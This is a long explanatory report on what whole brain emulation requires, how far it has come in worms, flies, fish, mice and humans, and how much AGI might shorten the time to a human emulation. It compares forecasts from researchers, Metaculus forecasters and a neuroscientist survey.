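# Brain emulation after AGI: how far advanced AI would speed it up, and whether it would still be wanted

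## What brain emulation requires and where it stands without AGI

A whole brain emulation, or emulation, is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built a complete emulation of any animal's brain, though partial models of several exist. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the engineering problem in a 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveyed the field again.

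A model can imitate what a brain does without sharing any of its workings. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a simulation. Their example is a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) trained on one person's diary, which could write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up an answer, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would contain the memory trace itself, if the brain had one.

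Researchers have not settled how closely an emulation must match the original brain. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, lists in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) what any viable candidate must include: the wiring between neurons, the influence of hormones and certain non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these. Some experts suspect that a faithful copy would have to model individual molecules, in which case current cost estimates are far too low.

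An emulation can be generic, behaving like a typical member of its species, or personal, keeping a particular individual's memories and character. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many animals or people to get enough. The first wiring diagram of a worm, published in 1986, was generic in this sense because it combined data from five worms. Nobody knows how much more accurate a personal emulation would need to be.

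### The steps

Technicians first fix the brain chemically after death to preserve its structure, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice in an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of data for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human brain. An alternative, expansion microscopy, swells preserved tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, which electron microscope images mostly do not show.

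The next step is to trace the neurons. Software decides which parts of each image belong to which neuron, which is called segmentation. It makes mistakes, splitting one neuron into pieces or merging several into one, and people correct these by hand, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses that join them. According to Schons, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has many more branches. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent small-animal projects. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, that cost would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

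A connectome is only a wiring diagram, so modellers have to add a functional model, the equations and parameters that describe how neurons respond to input. In a simple version, each neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. More detailed versions track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Schons estimates that even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. At the upper figure, a model of a human brain would need about 860 trillion parameters, compared with roughly one trillion for the leading AI models of late 2025. The model also needs plasticity rules, which describe how synapses and neurons change with experience over minutes to weeks. A model without them (a fixed-synapse model) cannot learn or form memories.

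Setting all those parameters requires recordings from living brains, which is where the field is furthest behind. Researchers can film about a million mouse neurons at roughly 20 frames per second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that capturing a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion readings a second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and even in the worm the record is about half.

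Running the finished model is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. With the simplest possible model neurons, a mouse brain would need about 20 of the graphics processors that AI companies use, and a human brain about 20,000. The processors would spend most of their time moving data, so a human model would probably run slowly.

Finally, researchers have to check the model against the animal. One test is whether the model predicts neural activity that the modellers did not use to set its parameters. Another is to connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Zanichelli and colleagues want a third kind of test, in which experimenters switch particular neurons on or off and see whether the brain and the model respond alike. The field has no agreed standard for passing any of these tests, so for now claims to have emulated an animal can mean very different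 things.

### How far the work has come, animal by animal

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly's brain about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion. The number of synapses in the human brain is much less certain. One estimate is 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron, but Schons's figures imply 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron, or 260 to 520 trillion in total.

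Researchers have about ten connectomes of the worm, and worm models in virtual bodies now reproduce basic crawling. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that Google Research has released a preliminary dataset combining activity and structure from the same larval zebrafish, an animal with about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body. Work on the fruit fly is the furthest along. Researchers have complete connectomes of both sexes, and *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a fixed-synapse model shown by Eon Systems in March 2026 walks and grooms in a simulated body. In the mouse, scientists have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and modelled a column that, according to the Allen Institute, has about 230,000 neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model of the human brain with all 86 billion neurons on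 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed.

The Fudan model is the least like an emulation of these, though it sounds the most advanced. Its makers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average. The model showed that the hardware can handle a simulation of this size. The largest human sample that anyone has imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

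Sceptics who doubt that a mouse can be emulated usually point out that four decades with a complete wiring diagram of the worm have not produced a convincing digital worm. Schons answers that activity data was missing, and that the worm is hard to record from because it bends and swings its head faster than tracking software can follow. That seems a fair explanation of the delay, but in giving it Schons concedes the sceptics' main point, that a connectome alone is not enough to produce an emulation.

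### Forecasts that assume no AGI

Schons forecasts that a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval fish, could come within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay the first human emulation to the end of the century. These estimates are for a generic brain. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work but doubts that the gains would extend to the whole process.

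The forecast depends on mapping becoming cheaper still and on researchers finding a way round the recording problem, neither of which has happened yet. Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, more than the forecast allows for the entire emulation. In the earlier *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) judged that robust whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. If so, a mouse emulation in the 2030s would depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach Schons describes as speculative.

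The Allen Institute also gives a vaguer estimate of a few decades for a human emulation, but this is hardly independent, because one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 survey. Sandberg's older median of about 2064 is now mostly of historical interest, although it falls well within Schons's error bars.

### Why most forecasters expect AGI first

The kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matters most for emulation is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Most forecasts put it earlier than human brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports a median of about 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and central estimates around 2030 from models that extrapolate computing power. A 2023 survey of AI researchers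 gave a median of 2047, the same as Schons's date for a human emulation. AGI still seems more likely to come first, because the survey's median was 13 years earlier than the previous year's, AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and Schons's error bars extend only towards later dates. Data for emulation is also harder to get. AI developers could train their models on text that was already on the internet, whereas laboratories must extract the data for emulation from brain tissue, a little at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

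### What counts as AGI

If AGI comes first, the lag between its arrival and the first human emulation depends on how AGI is defined. If the first human emulation comes in the late 2040s, as Schons projects, and AI does nothing to bring it forward, the lag is more than twenty years for someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2026, about fifteen years by the Metaculus date, and almost nothing by the 2023 survey. A stricter definition shortens the lag both because AGI arrives later and because the AI that meets the definition will be more capable and should finish the remaining work faster.

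Sarma and colleagues collect published definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A more demanding definition requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Another is specific to science and covers the whole research process, from hypothesis to experiment. This one is the most relevant to emulation, because a system could handle typical office work and still be little help in deciding which proteins to stain in a mouse's cortex. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, and when people use it widely. A neuroscience laboratory would see the effect only at the later point.

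OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). On whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

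AI systems already meet some of the looser definitions of AGI, and have met a few of them for years. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models were already general, if not yet very good (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, current systems had reached "emerging", the lowest level on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI, but not the next level, "competent". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* holds that Astra meets a definition the consultancy published 13 months earlier. That definition covers systems that work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is far short of running a brain-mapping project.

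The evidence on stricter definitions is patchier. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. It scored GPT-5 at 57%, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the figure surely understates what 2026 systems can do. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, yet scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Those results do not suggest that it can do nearly all intellectual work at a skilled human's level. As of December 2026, AGI in that sense has not demonstrably arrived, and the lag has not begun. It remains open how long the lag will last, and whether anyone would still finish the work once AI could do the thinking.

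## The view that emulation would follow AGI within a few years

Brain emulation is a small field with an enormous amount of skilled work left to do. AI that could do this work as well as a good researcher would end the shortage of researchers at once, because it could run in as many copies as the hardware allowed. Several writers conclude that emulation could arrive soon after such AI, though few have tried to estimate how soon.

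### The general argument

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, made the broadest version of the argument in a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would also be better at research. He therefore expected the first one to rapidly develop any technology that people can already foresee. One of these was uploading, another name for making a personal emulation. He listed it as an application of molecular manufacturing, the construction of objects with atomic precision. The essay gives no dates and does not work through the steps.

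According to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, the roadmap that Bostrom and Sandberg wrote five years later concluded that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology trends continued and the field received enough investment.

Holden Karnofsky's *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (2021) explores what would follow if computers could run detailed simulations of specific people. A companion piece on his blog Cold Takes, *Digital People FAQ*, covers timing. He writes that neuroscientists seem nowhere near understanding the brain well enough to start on uploading, and he sees no good way to forecast when they will. He still thinks digital people could arrive in the next few decades, because somebody may first invent AI that dramatically speeds up research, and many new technologies could then emerge quickly.

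Karnofsky guesses that the hard part of brain emulation is observing and characterising what a brain does, and that existing computers may already be powerful enough to run the resulting model. His case therefore depends on AI speeding up the observation of brains, which is the part of the work that most needs a laboratory.

He has in mind AI that automates scientific and technological progress. In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the series that contains both pieces, he put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Much of his "few decades" is therefore the wait for that AI. Someone who accepts the newer Metaculus median of about 2033 for AGI could keep the rest of his reasoning and expect digital people much sooner than he did.

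He never puts a figure on the lag. He writes that AI could lead quickly to digital people "or similarly significant technology", so his claim could hold even if digital people did not arrive quickly. He also concedes that he could have said more about how complete the automation would have to be. This is a serious gap for emulation, because if AI did all the thinking in neuroscience but none of the bench work, experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow.

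The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) are more guarded in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They think detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they are feasible at all, but may also come sooner than current progress suggests. Part of their reason is that AI already fills gaps in brain data, removes noise from images, and carries out most of a process that runs from cutting up tissue to reconstructing a fragment of a connectome. They also argue that if AI causes explosive growth in many fields, for instance by supplying large amounts of skilled research labour, emulation should speed up too. For this second argument they cite Karnofsky and the 2008 roadmap, among others, so the paper adds little independent support.

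All of these arguments rest on the idea that a vast supply of intelligence would speed up many technologies, including emulation. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether emulation would take six months or thirty years after AGI. The timing depends on how much of the remaining work is intellectual.

### A schedule in months

The most detailed numerical estimate appeared online in April 2026. Its author estimated that a human emulation would take at least about a year if AGI arrived tomorrow. The author is not enthusiastic about emulation, and argues in the same piece that it would come too late to help make the arrival of advanced AI safer. That argument gives the author more reason to overestimate the time needed than to underestimate it, which makes such a short estimate more credible.

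But the figures are rough estimates. The author wrote the main text with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the cost and equipment calculations. These calculations are not always consistent. One appendix allows four to five days to prepare and image a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, but the steps it lists total only about two days.

The author assumes that superintelligent AI would remove every bottleneck that is not physical. Tracing neurons through the images would take almost no effort, and AI would pick the most informative experiments and write much better simulations. But neurons in a dish would still take as long to mature, and chemicals as long to soak into tissue, as they do now. The author adds up these waits to estimate the lag between AGI and emulation.

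The first step is to learn how neurons respond to input and change with experience, which the author expects to take 3 to 12 months. Technicians would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled way, then chemically fix them and measure their molecular state. Each measurement destroys the cell, so tracking a change over a day requires fixing many similar cells at different times. Neurons also need one to three months to mature before technicians can experiment on them, whatever the budget.

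How often researchers would have to repeat that wait depends on how well computers can simulate the molecules inside a neuron. If simulations can replace most of the experiments, two batches of neurons might be enough, one to work out the rules and another to check them, and the author allows 3 to 6 months for this. If simulations fall short, the author expects three or four batches over 6 to 12 months. Researchers would not have to start again for each new person, because people probably differ mostly in how their brains are wired, not in the rules by which the wiring changes.

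Two to four months of work on mice would follow. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who failed to stain an important protein could not go back and stain it later. That mistake would be much less serious with a mouse than with a human. They would scan at least one complete mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's. If something was wrong, they would change the method and try again, which would take weeks to months each time. The author allows for one or two of these rounds.

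The mouse scan itself is supposed to take weeks. Twenty of the electron microscopes now in use would need about four years, so the estimate only makes sense if researchers have already switched to faster methods and built far more equipment.

The human scan would take another 2 to 4 months. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks and image them by expansion microscopy, and software would join the images. The author estimates that chemical preparation would take at least several weeks. Imaging speed would be limited only by the number of microscopes available.

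| Stage | Fast | Slow | Main physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons behave and change | 3 months | 12 months | Time for neurons to mature |
| Validating the method on a mouse | 2 months | 4 months | Chemical preparation and repeat attempts |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 months | 4 months | Chemical preparation and number of microscopes |
| Sum, with no overlap | 7 months | 20 months | |

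The author gives slightly different totals of about 6 months at the very optimistic end and easily more than 12 months realistically. The optimistic total is a month less than the sum of the three low estimates, probably because some of the work would overlap. Technicians could scan a mouse while the first neurons were still maturing, and factories could build microscopes at the same time. The midpoints of the three ranges add up to 13.5 months, close to the realistic figure, and the author uses 12 months in a later calculation.

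Most of the work must be done in sequence. A scanned mouse brain is no use as a test until researchers have at least a first version of the rules to run it with, and it would be reckless to destroy a human brain using a method that had not yet worked on a mouse. Another ten thousand AI researchers could not change that. They could shorten the thinking between stages, but on this view it already takes almost no time.

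The author also has a difficult goal, which is to emulate a specific person's brain in a form that can learn. A model of a generic brain with fixed synapses would need less. The author thinks the behaviour of neurons over milliseconds to seconds is fairly well understood, and that the slower changes are the main uncertainty. Researchers who only needed a model that behaved plausibly for a few minutes could presumably skip much of the first stage and finish several months earlier.

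### What has to go right

The author asks what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow and then lists the bottlenecks that "superintelligent AI" would remove. This assumes that both would arrive at once, but superintelligence might come later. AI that merely matched skilled humans could trace neurons and plan experiments on an enormous scale, but it might not invent simulations good enough to replace laboratory work, and the longer version of the first stage would then apply. If superintelligence took another three years to arrive, the lag after AGI could be four years or more, less the time saved by whatever work human-level AI had finished in the meantime.

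This may explain an inconsistency in the piece. In the summary, the author says that emulation could come several years after AGI but probably not several months after, whereas in the body the author argues only for a minimum of about one year. The two are compatible if one year is the least that the physical steps allow and several years is what the author expects. But the author never explains the additional years, and someone who reads only the summary would expect a much longer lag than the schedule supports.

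The fastest version also requires about $10 billion of equipment, so that as much of the human scan as possible can run in parallel. That is much less than the hundreds of billions of dollars companies now spend on AI, but the machines do not exist yet. Finishing the scan in three months would take tens of thousands of microscopes, and manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The author considers building them a modest industrial job, limited mainly by the supply of cameras, lasers and other components. It would still be a large change for a field whose work, as Schons points out, is scattered across separate academic laboratories.

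The spending is harder to justify because, to have the microscopes ready in time, funders would have to pay for them before the mouse experiments had shown what the microscopes needed to detect. If the experiments showed that technicians had to stain for many more proteins, the time and cost of the human scan would rise in proportion to the extra rounds of staining. A cautious funder would wait for the mouse results, and the time spent building the microscopes would then count towards the lag.

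The 6-month total also leaves no room for failure. If each of the three stages independently had a 70% chance of succeeding the first time, all three would do so only about a third of the time. A bad batch of neurons would delay the project by up to three months, and even an optimistic cycle of testing and fixing the mouse method takes about two. If every stage ran at its slow end, and researchers then needed one more batch of neurons, two more rounds with mice and a second human scan, the total would be 31 months. None of these setbacks would be surprising in a project that nobody has attempted before. The author also suggests that a careful team might want to test the method on other species, such as monkeys, before trying it on a person.

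Checking that an emulation stays accurate over time is probably the hardest step to speed up. The author expects that slightly wrong plasticity rules would produce a recognisable but altered emulation, much as long-term drug use can change a person's learning, emotions and personality. A short behavioural test could easily miss such changes. Connections between neurons form and disappear over days to weeks, so a few months of work on mice would cover only a few such cycles, and researchers would have to make their repairs in the same period. They could record in advance how ordinary mice learn and forget over longer periods, but they would still have to run the emulation long enough to compare it with those records. The author expects a human emulation to run at no more than about five times natural speed.

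Bradley and Saad raise a related difficulty in a fictional scenario meant to explore the ethics of emulation. In 2080, a company makes a human emulation by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first the emulation can barely think. It reaches a dreamlike state only after trial and error equivalent to several million years of brain activity, and needs about another million years before its thoughts become coherent. The story is not a forecast, and an emulation of one intact brain might need far less adjustment than an average of thousands. But the April 2026 schedule ends with the human scan and includes no time for tuning a human emulation.

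With these allowances, one to three years after superintelligence arrives is a fairer reading of the author's figures than 6 or 12 months. That would still be very fast for a project that might otherwise take until the end of the century.

The lag could also be shorter than the schedule if superintelligence found a better way to read a brain than slicing it up. The author doubts this, because the information lies in features about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and much of it is unique to the individual. Light scatters too much to show such detail deep inside a living brain, and magnetic resonance imaging is thousands of times too coarse. The author admits to not having looked hard for alternatives and mentions tiny robots only in passing, but Bostrom had roughly that kind of technology in mind. If molecular machines could record a brain from the inside,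 the weeks of chemical preparation would no longer set a minimum. However, developing those machines would presumably also take experiments, and Bostrom's essay gives no reason to think these would take less time than growing neurons and scanning mice.

### Whether a head start would help

According to the schedule, emulation research done before AGI arrives would hardly shorten the lag between AGI and emulation. If AGI came in three years, the research done by then would save about half a month. The estimated saving rises to one month if AGI takes five years, two months if it takes ten, and three months if it takes twenty.

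The author argues that the slowest step, learning how neurons change, needs AI close to AGI, and almost nobody works on it now. Scanning mice and building microscopes could happen alongside that step after AGI, so doing them in advance would save little time. A complete mouse connectome might turn out to be useless anyway if its makers had not recorded the right molecules. The field also could not spend a large sum quickly, because hiring and training people and setting up new laboratories takes years.

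For AGI in three or five years this seems about right. The twenty-year figure is much harder to accept, because Schons thinks a first human emulation could be finished by the late 2040s without any help from AGI. If so, the work would be nearly complete when AGI arrived in 2046, and far more than three months would have been saved. The author replies that Schons is forecasting something easier, a generic brain with fixed synapses. Schons's forecast is for a generic brain, but it lists wiring that changes with use as a requirement, so the claim about fixed synapses is doubtful.

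Most of the disagreement is probably about spending. The author assumes that the whole field would spend about $3 billion over the twenty years, while Schons expects the first human emulation alone to cost tens of billions. With the smaller budget, most of the work would remain when AGI arrived, even if it arrived in the 2040s. A human emulation could follow AGI almost immediately, or come before it, if the field had the larger budget.

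## The view that laboratory work would keep emulation a decade or more away

The April 2026 schedule is short because it contains few waits: two to four batches of neurons, one or two rounds of work on mice, and one human scan. People who expect a longer lag can accept that AI would speed up the intellectual work enormously. But they doubt whether so few rounds of laboratory work would be enough, and whether faster thinking would shorten each round much.

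### Dozens of steps in sequence

Schons expects "extraordinary acceleration" from AI in some parts of emulation research, but doubts that the gains would multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. If AI made it a hundred times faster both to align brain images and to trace neurons through them, researchers would save time on those two steps but would still have to wait for the tissue to absorb its stains. The project as a whole would therefore not go ten thousand times faster.

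A mistake in one step can also ruin the steps after it. Suppose a project has 30 steps and each goes right 95% of the time. If researchers notice every mistake immediately and repeat only the step that failed, mistakes add about 5% to the work. If they discover mistakes only when the finished model doesn't work properly, only about one attempt in five will succeed, so they should expect to go through the whole process nearly five times. Emulation probably falls in between. A torn slice is obvious under the microscope, but nobody may realise that an unstained protein mattered until the emulation fails to behave like the animal.

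Work on the larval zebrafish gives some idea of how often such projects fail. According to Schons, researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one fish during behavioural tasks and then scan the same fish's brain. The project started in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million, though the fish's brain has only about a millionth as many neurons as a human's. It is hard to say how many of the failures a very capable AI would have avoided by planning better. Schons expects later datasets of this kind to be much cheaper, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out the method.

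Methods for recording brain activity often don't carry over between species. To film neurons, scientists usually engineer them to glow when active, and for some species they lack the genetic tools to do this. Some animals cannot tolerate the restraint that a microscope requires, and in large brains most neurons lie too deep for light to reach. Mapping carries over much better, because cutting, imaging and tracing work in roughly the same way in any brain. Moving from mouse to human might therefore be fairly quick for mapping but slow for anything that needs a living subject.

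Zanichelli and colleagues argue that only experiments can settle which biological details an emulation needs. They want researchers to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, build models from the data, and use the models' failures to decide what to measure next. Success in these animals would guide the much larger investment that mammals require. AI could shorten each round, but skipping rounds would be harder. Recordings of an undisturbed brain often fit many different model settings equally well, and more reasoning about the same recordings would not show which setting is right, so researchers have to switch neurons on or off and observe the effects.

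Schons also points out that much of the skill is tacit, learned through years or decades of hands-on training. An AI that had read every published protocol might still give poor advice on how to section a brain. Skilled people are also scarce, with Zanichelli and colleagues estimating no more than about 5,000 worldwide, even counting those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), which contains the schedule in months, estimates that a one-year human scan would need 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

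The need for tacit skill still seems the weakest of Schons's reasons to expect a long lag. AI could watch experienced technicians, question them and train new ones. In a factory-style process, each worker would also have to master only one part of the job.

New findings could make the task bigger, which is harder to plan for. Schons gives the example of discovering that an accurate model of a neuron needs hundreds of molecular markers rather than a few. Current staining methods can show about 20 in the same tissue, and only by staining it repeatedly. After such a discovery, researchers would have to develop and test a new method before they could scan anything useful.

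### Amodei's exception for uploading

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would increase the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He applies the same estimate to neuroscience, where he once built probes to study small groups of neurons, and expects cures for most mental illness in that time. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technological and societal challenges "likely put it outside the 5-10 year window", even with powerful AI.

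His "powerful AI" is well above most definitions of AGI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work on its own for weeks at a time, and could direct people and laboratory equipment. Its developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. If uploading would still be more than a decade away when such AI arrived, it would presumably be even further away when AI only matched skilled humans.

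Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. One is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Another is a lack of data. He compares this to particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Emulation researchers also lack data, because nobody can record most of a mammal's neurons at once.

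Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. In a brain model, a small error in one neuron's starting state might grow until the model's activity no longer matched the original's moment by moment. This would make the emulation harder to check, though it could still be a good one if it behaved in ways typical of the original.

The fourth limit is human constraints. An AI that respected the law could not skip the approval process for experiments on people, and Amodei notes that regulation and public reluctance have held back technologies that worked well. A project that destroys a human brain and then runs a copy of it would surely meet more resistance than a new drug.

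The last limit is physical law, which researchers can sometimes work around. Light microscopes cannot resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many structures in neurons are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, got around this limit. Amodei expects AI to produce many more such inventions, so that limits that look fixed at first would matter less over time.

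Amodei says very little about why uploading should take so long, except that the topic could fill its own essay. His figures don't obviously lead to that conclusion. Schons's central forecast puts a human emulation a little over 20 years away without AGI, and Amodei's tenfold compression would cut that to about two years. Even Schons's latest date, near the end of the century, would be only about seven years away. Amodei must therefore think that uploading is more than a century away at the normal pace, that AI would speed it up less than the rest of neuroscience, or that society would hold it back.

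Amodei's essay gives some support to the idea that AI would speed up uploading less than other brain research. He suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate won't matter for most interesting questions about how brains compute. If so, AI could find a treatment for depression without copying anyone's brain, whereas emulating a particular person would still require data on all 86 billion of their neurons.

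But Amodei also had a reason unrelated to timing for leaving uploading out. He says he wanted to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, and names uploaded minds as one of the topics that make people take such predictions less seriously. His remark about the timing of uploading is an informed guess and carries less weight than his estimate for biology, which he defends at length.

### What forecasters and neuroscientists expect

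Forecasters on Metaculus think uploading is very unlikely to follow AGI quickly. In November 2025, 76 of them gave it a 1% chance on a question by the user will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* By around the middle of 2026, the figure had risen to 4.5%, from 85 forecasters. Over the same period, their estimate of the chance that uploading would come before AGI fell from 1% to 0.5%. With so few forecasters, a handful of new or revised forecasts could account for either change.

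These forecasters do not seem pessimistic about biology in general. In November 2025, they gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. Like Amodei, they seem to think uploading is a much harder problem than ageing.

They do not seem to expect a long wait for superintelligence either. In mid-2026, their median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and their median estimate was that superintelligence would follow about 28 months later, in early 2030. That is slightly before their median date for the first fully general system, November 2030. Different people answered each question, so the dates are not fully consistent, but superintelligence would probably be available for most of the five years in question.

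The respondents' median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is about 7.4% a year, although only 35 people answered. That is fast by today's standards, but well short of the explosive growth that Bradley and Saad had in mind when they argued that emulation would speed up too. At that rate, tens of thousands of specialised microscopes might still take years to build.

Metaculus also has an older question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), listed elsewhere as *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*. In October 2025, 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance. To count, the emulated human must be functioning, lasting and sane, and must come from a direct simulation of the connectome. A model that ran for a few seconds and then broke down would not count. Emulation must arrive before any other digital system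 that equals or surpasses humans in most or all core cognitive abilities. The question resolves as ambiguous if neither exists by 2060.

At that time, 173 forecasters put the first full emulation of a human brain in November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. The question does not mention AGI, but the forecasters presumably took it into account, since the median date for AGI on the same site is around 2030. If so, they expected emulation to come about four decades after AGI.

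Neuroscientists gave later dates still. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain stores memories, and 279 had work listed at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The researchers asked by what year somebody would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human, and respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The medians were:

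| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded. The invitation described the survey only as one about the neuroscience of memory, so views on emulation probably did not affect who replied. The late dates are rough because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150. A median of 2125 could therefore stand for anything from about 2110 to the late 2130s.

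The survey also set a higher standard than Schons does, defining an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the biological brain it was based on. For a human, that means a personal emulation, whereas Schons's date in the late 2040s is for a generic one. This probably explains part of the gap of more than 70 years between the two dates, but the neuroscientists also seem more pessimistic about the science itself. The difference in standards matters little for a worm, which has very little personality to preserve, yet they put even a worm emulation at 2045, while Schons expects a fruit fly or larval fish within three to eight years.

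Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not tell respondents whether to assume that AGI would arrive, so some may have imagined ordinary progress and others may have allowed for powerful AI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), the source of the "few decades" estimate, also leaves this unclear, and mentions AI's part in the work only as something for scientists to consider. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives researchers' estimate that mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, without their assumptions about AI.

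Different groups may also have different expectations. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulation at the McGovern Institute, says people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions the subject, while people in Boston tend to give him suspicious looks.

### How much depends on the physical work

An example shows why people who agree about AI can disagree so much about the lag. Suppose that a human emulation would take 20 years without AGI, that 70% of this time is intellectual work, and that AGI makes the intellectual work 100 times faster. The 14 years of intellectual work would shrink to about seven weeks, but the 6 years of physical work would remain, so the programme would take about 6.1 years. Speeding up the intellectual work further could save at most another seven weeks. If AGI also made the physical work five times faster, the programme would take about 1.3 years.

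More generally, suppose a programme would take *N* years without AGI, and a share *p* of that time would go to physical work. If AGI speeds up the intellectual work by a factor *a* and the physical work by a factor *b*, the programme takes *N* × [(1 − *p*)/*a* + *p*/*b*] years. The table fixes *a* at 100 and varies the other values. The 70-year programme roughly matches the late end of Schons's range.

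| Time needed without AGI | Physical share | Physical work unchanged | Physical work 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 30% | 6.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 50% | 10.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 70 years | 30% | 21.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 70 years | 50% | 35.4 years | 7.4 years |

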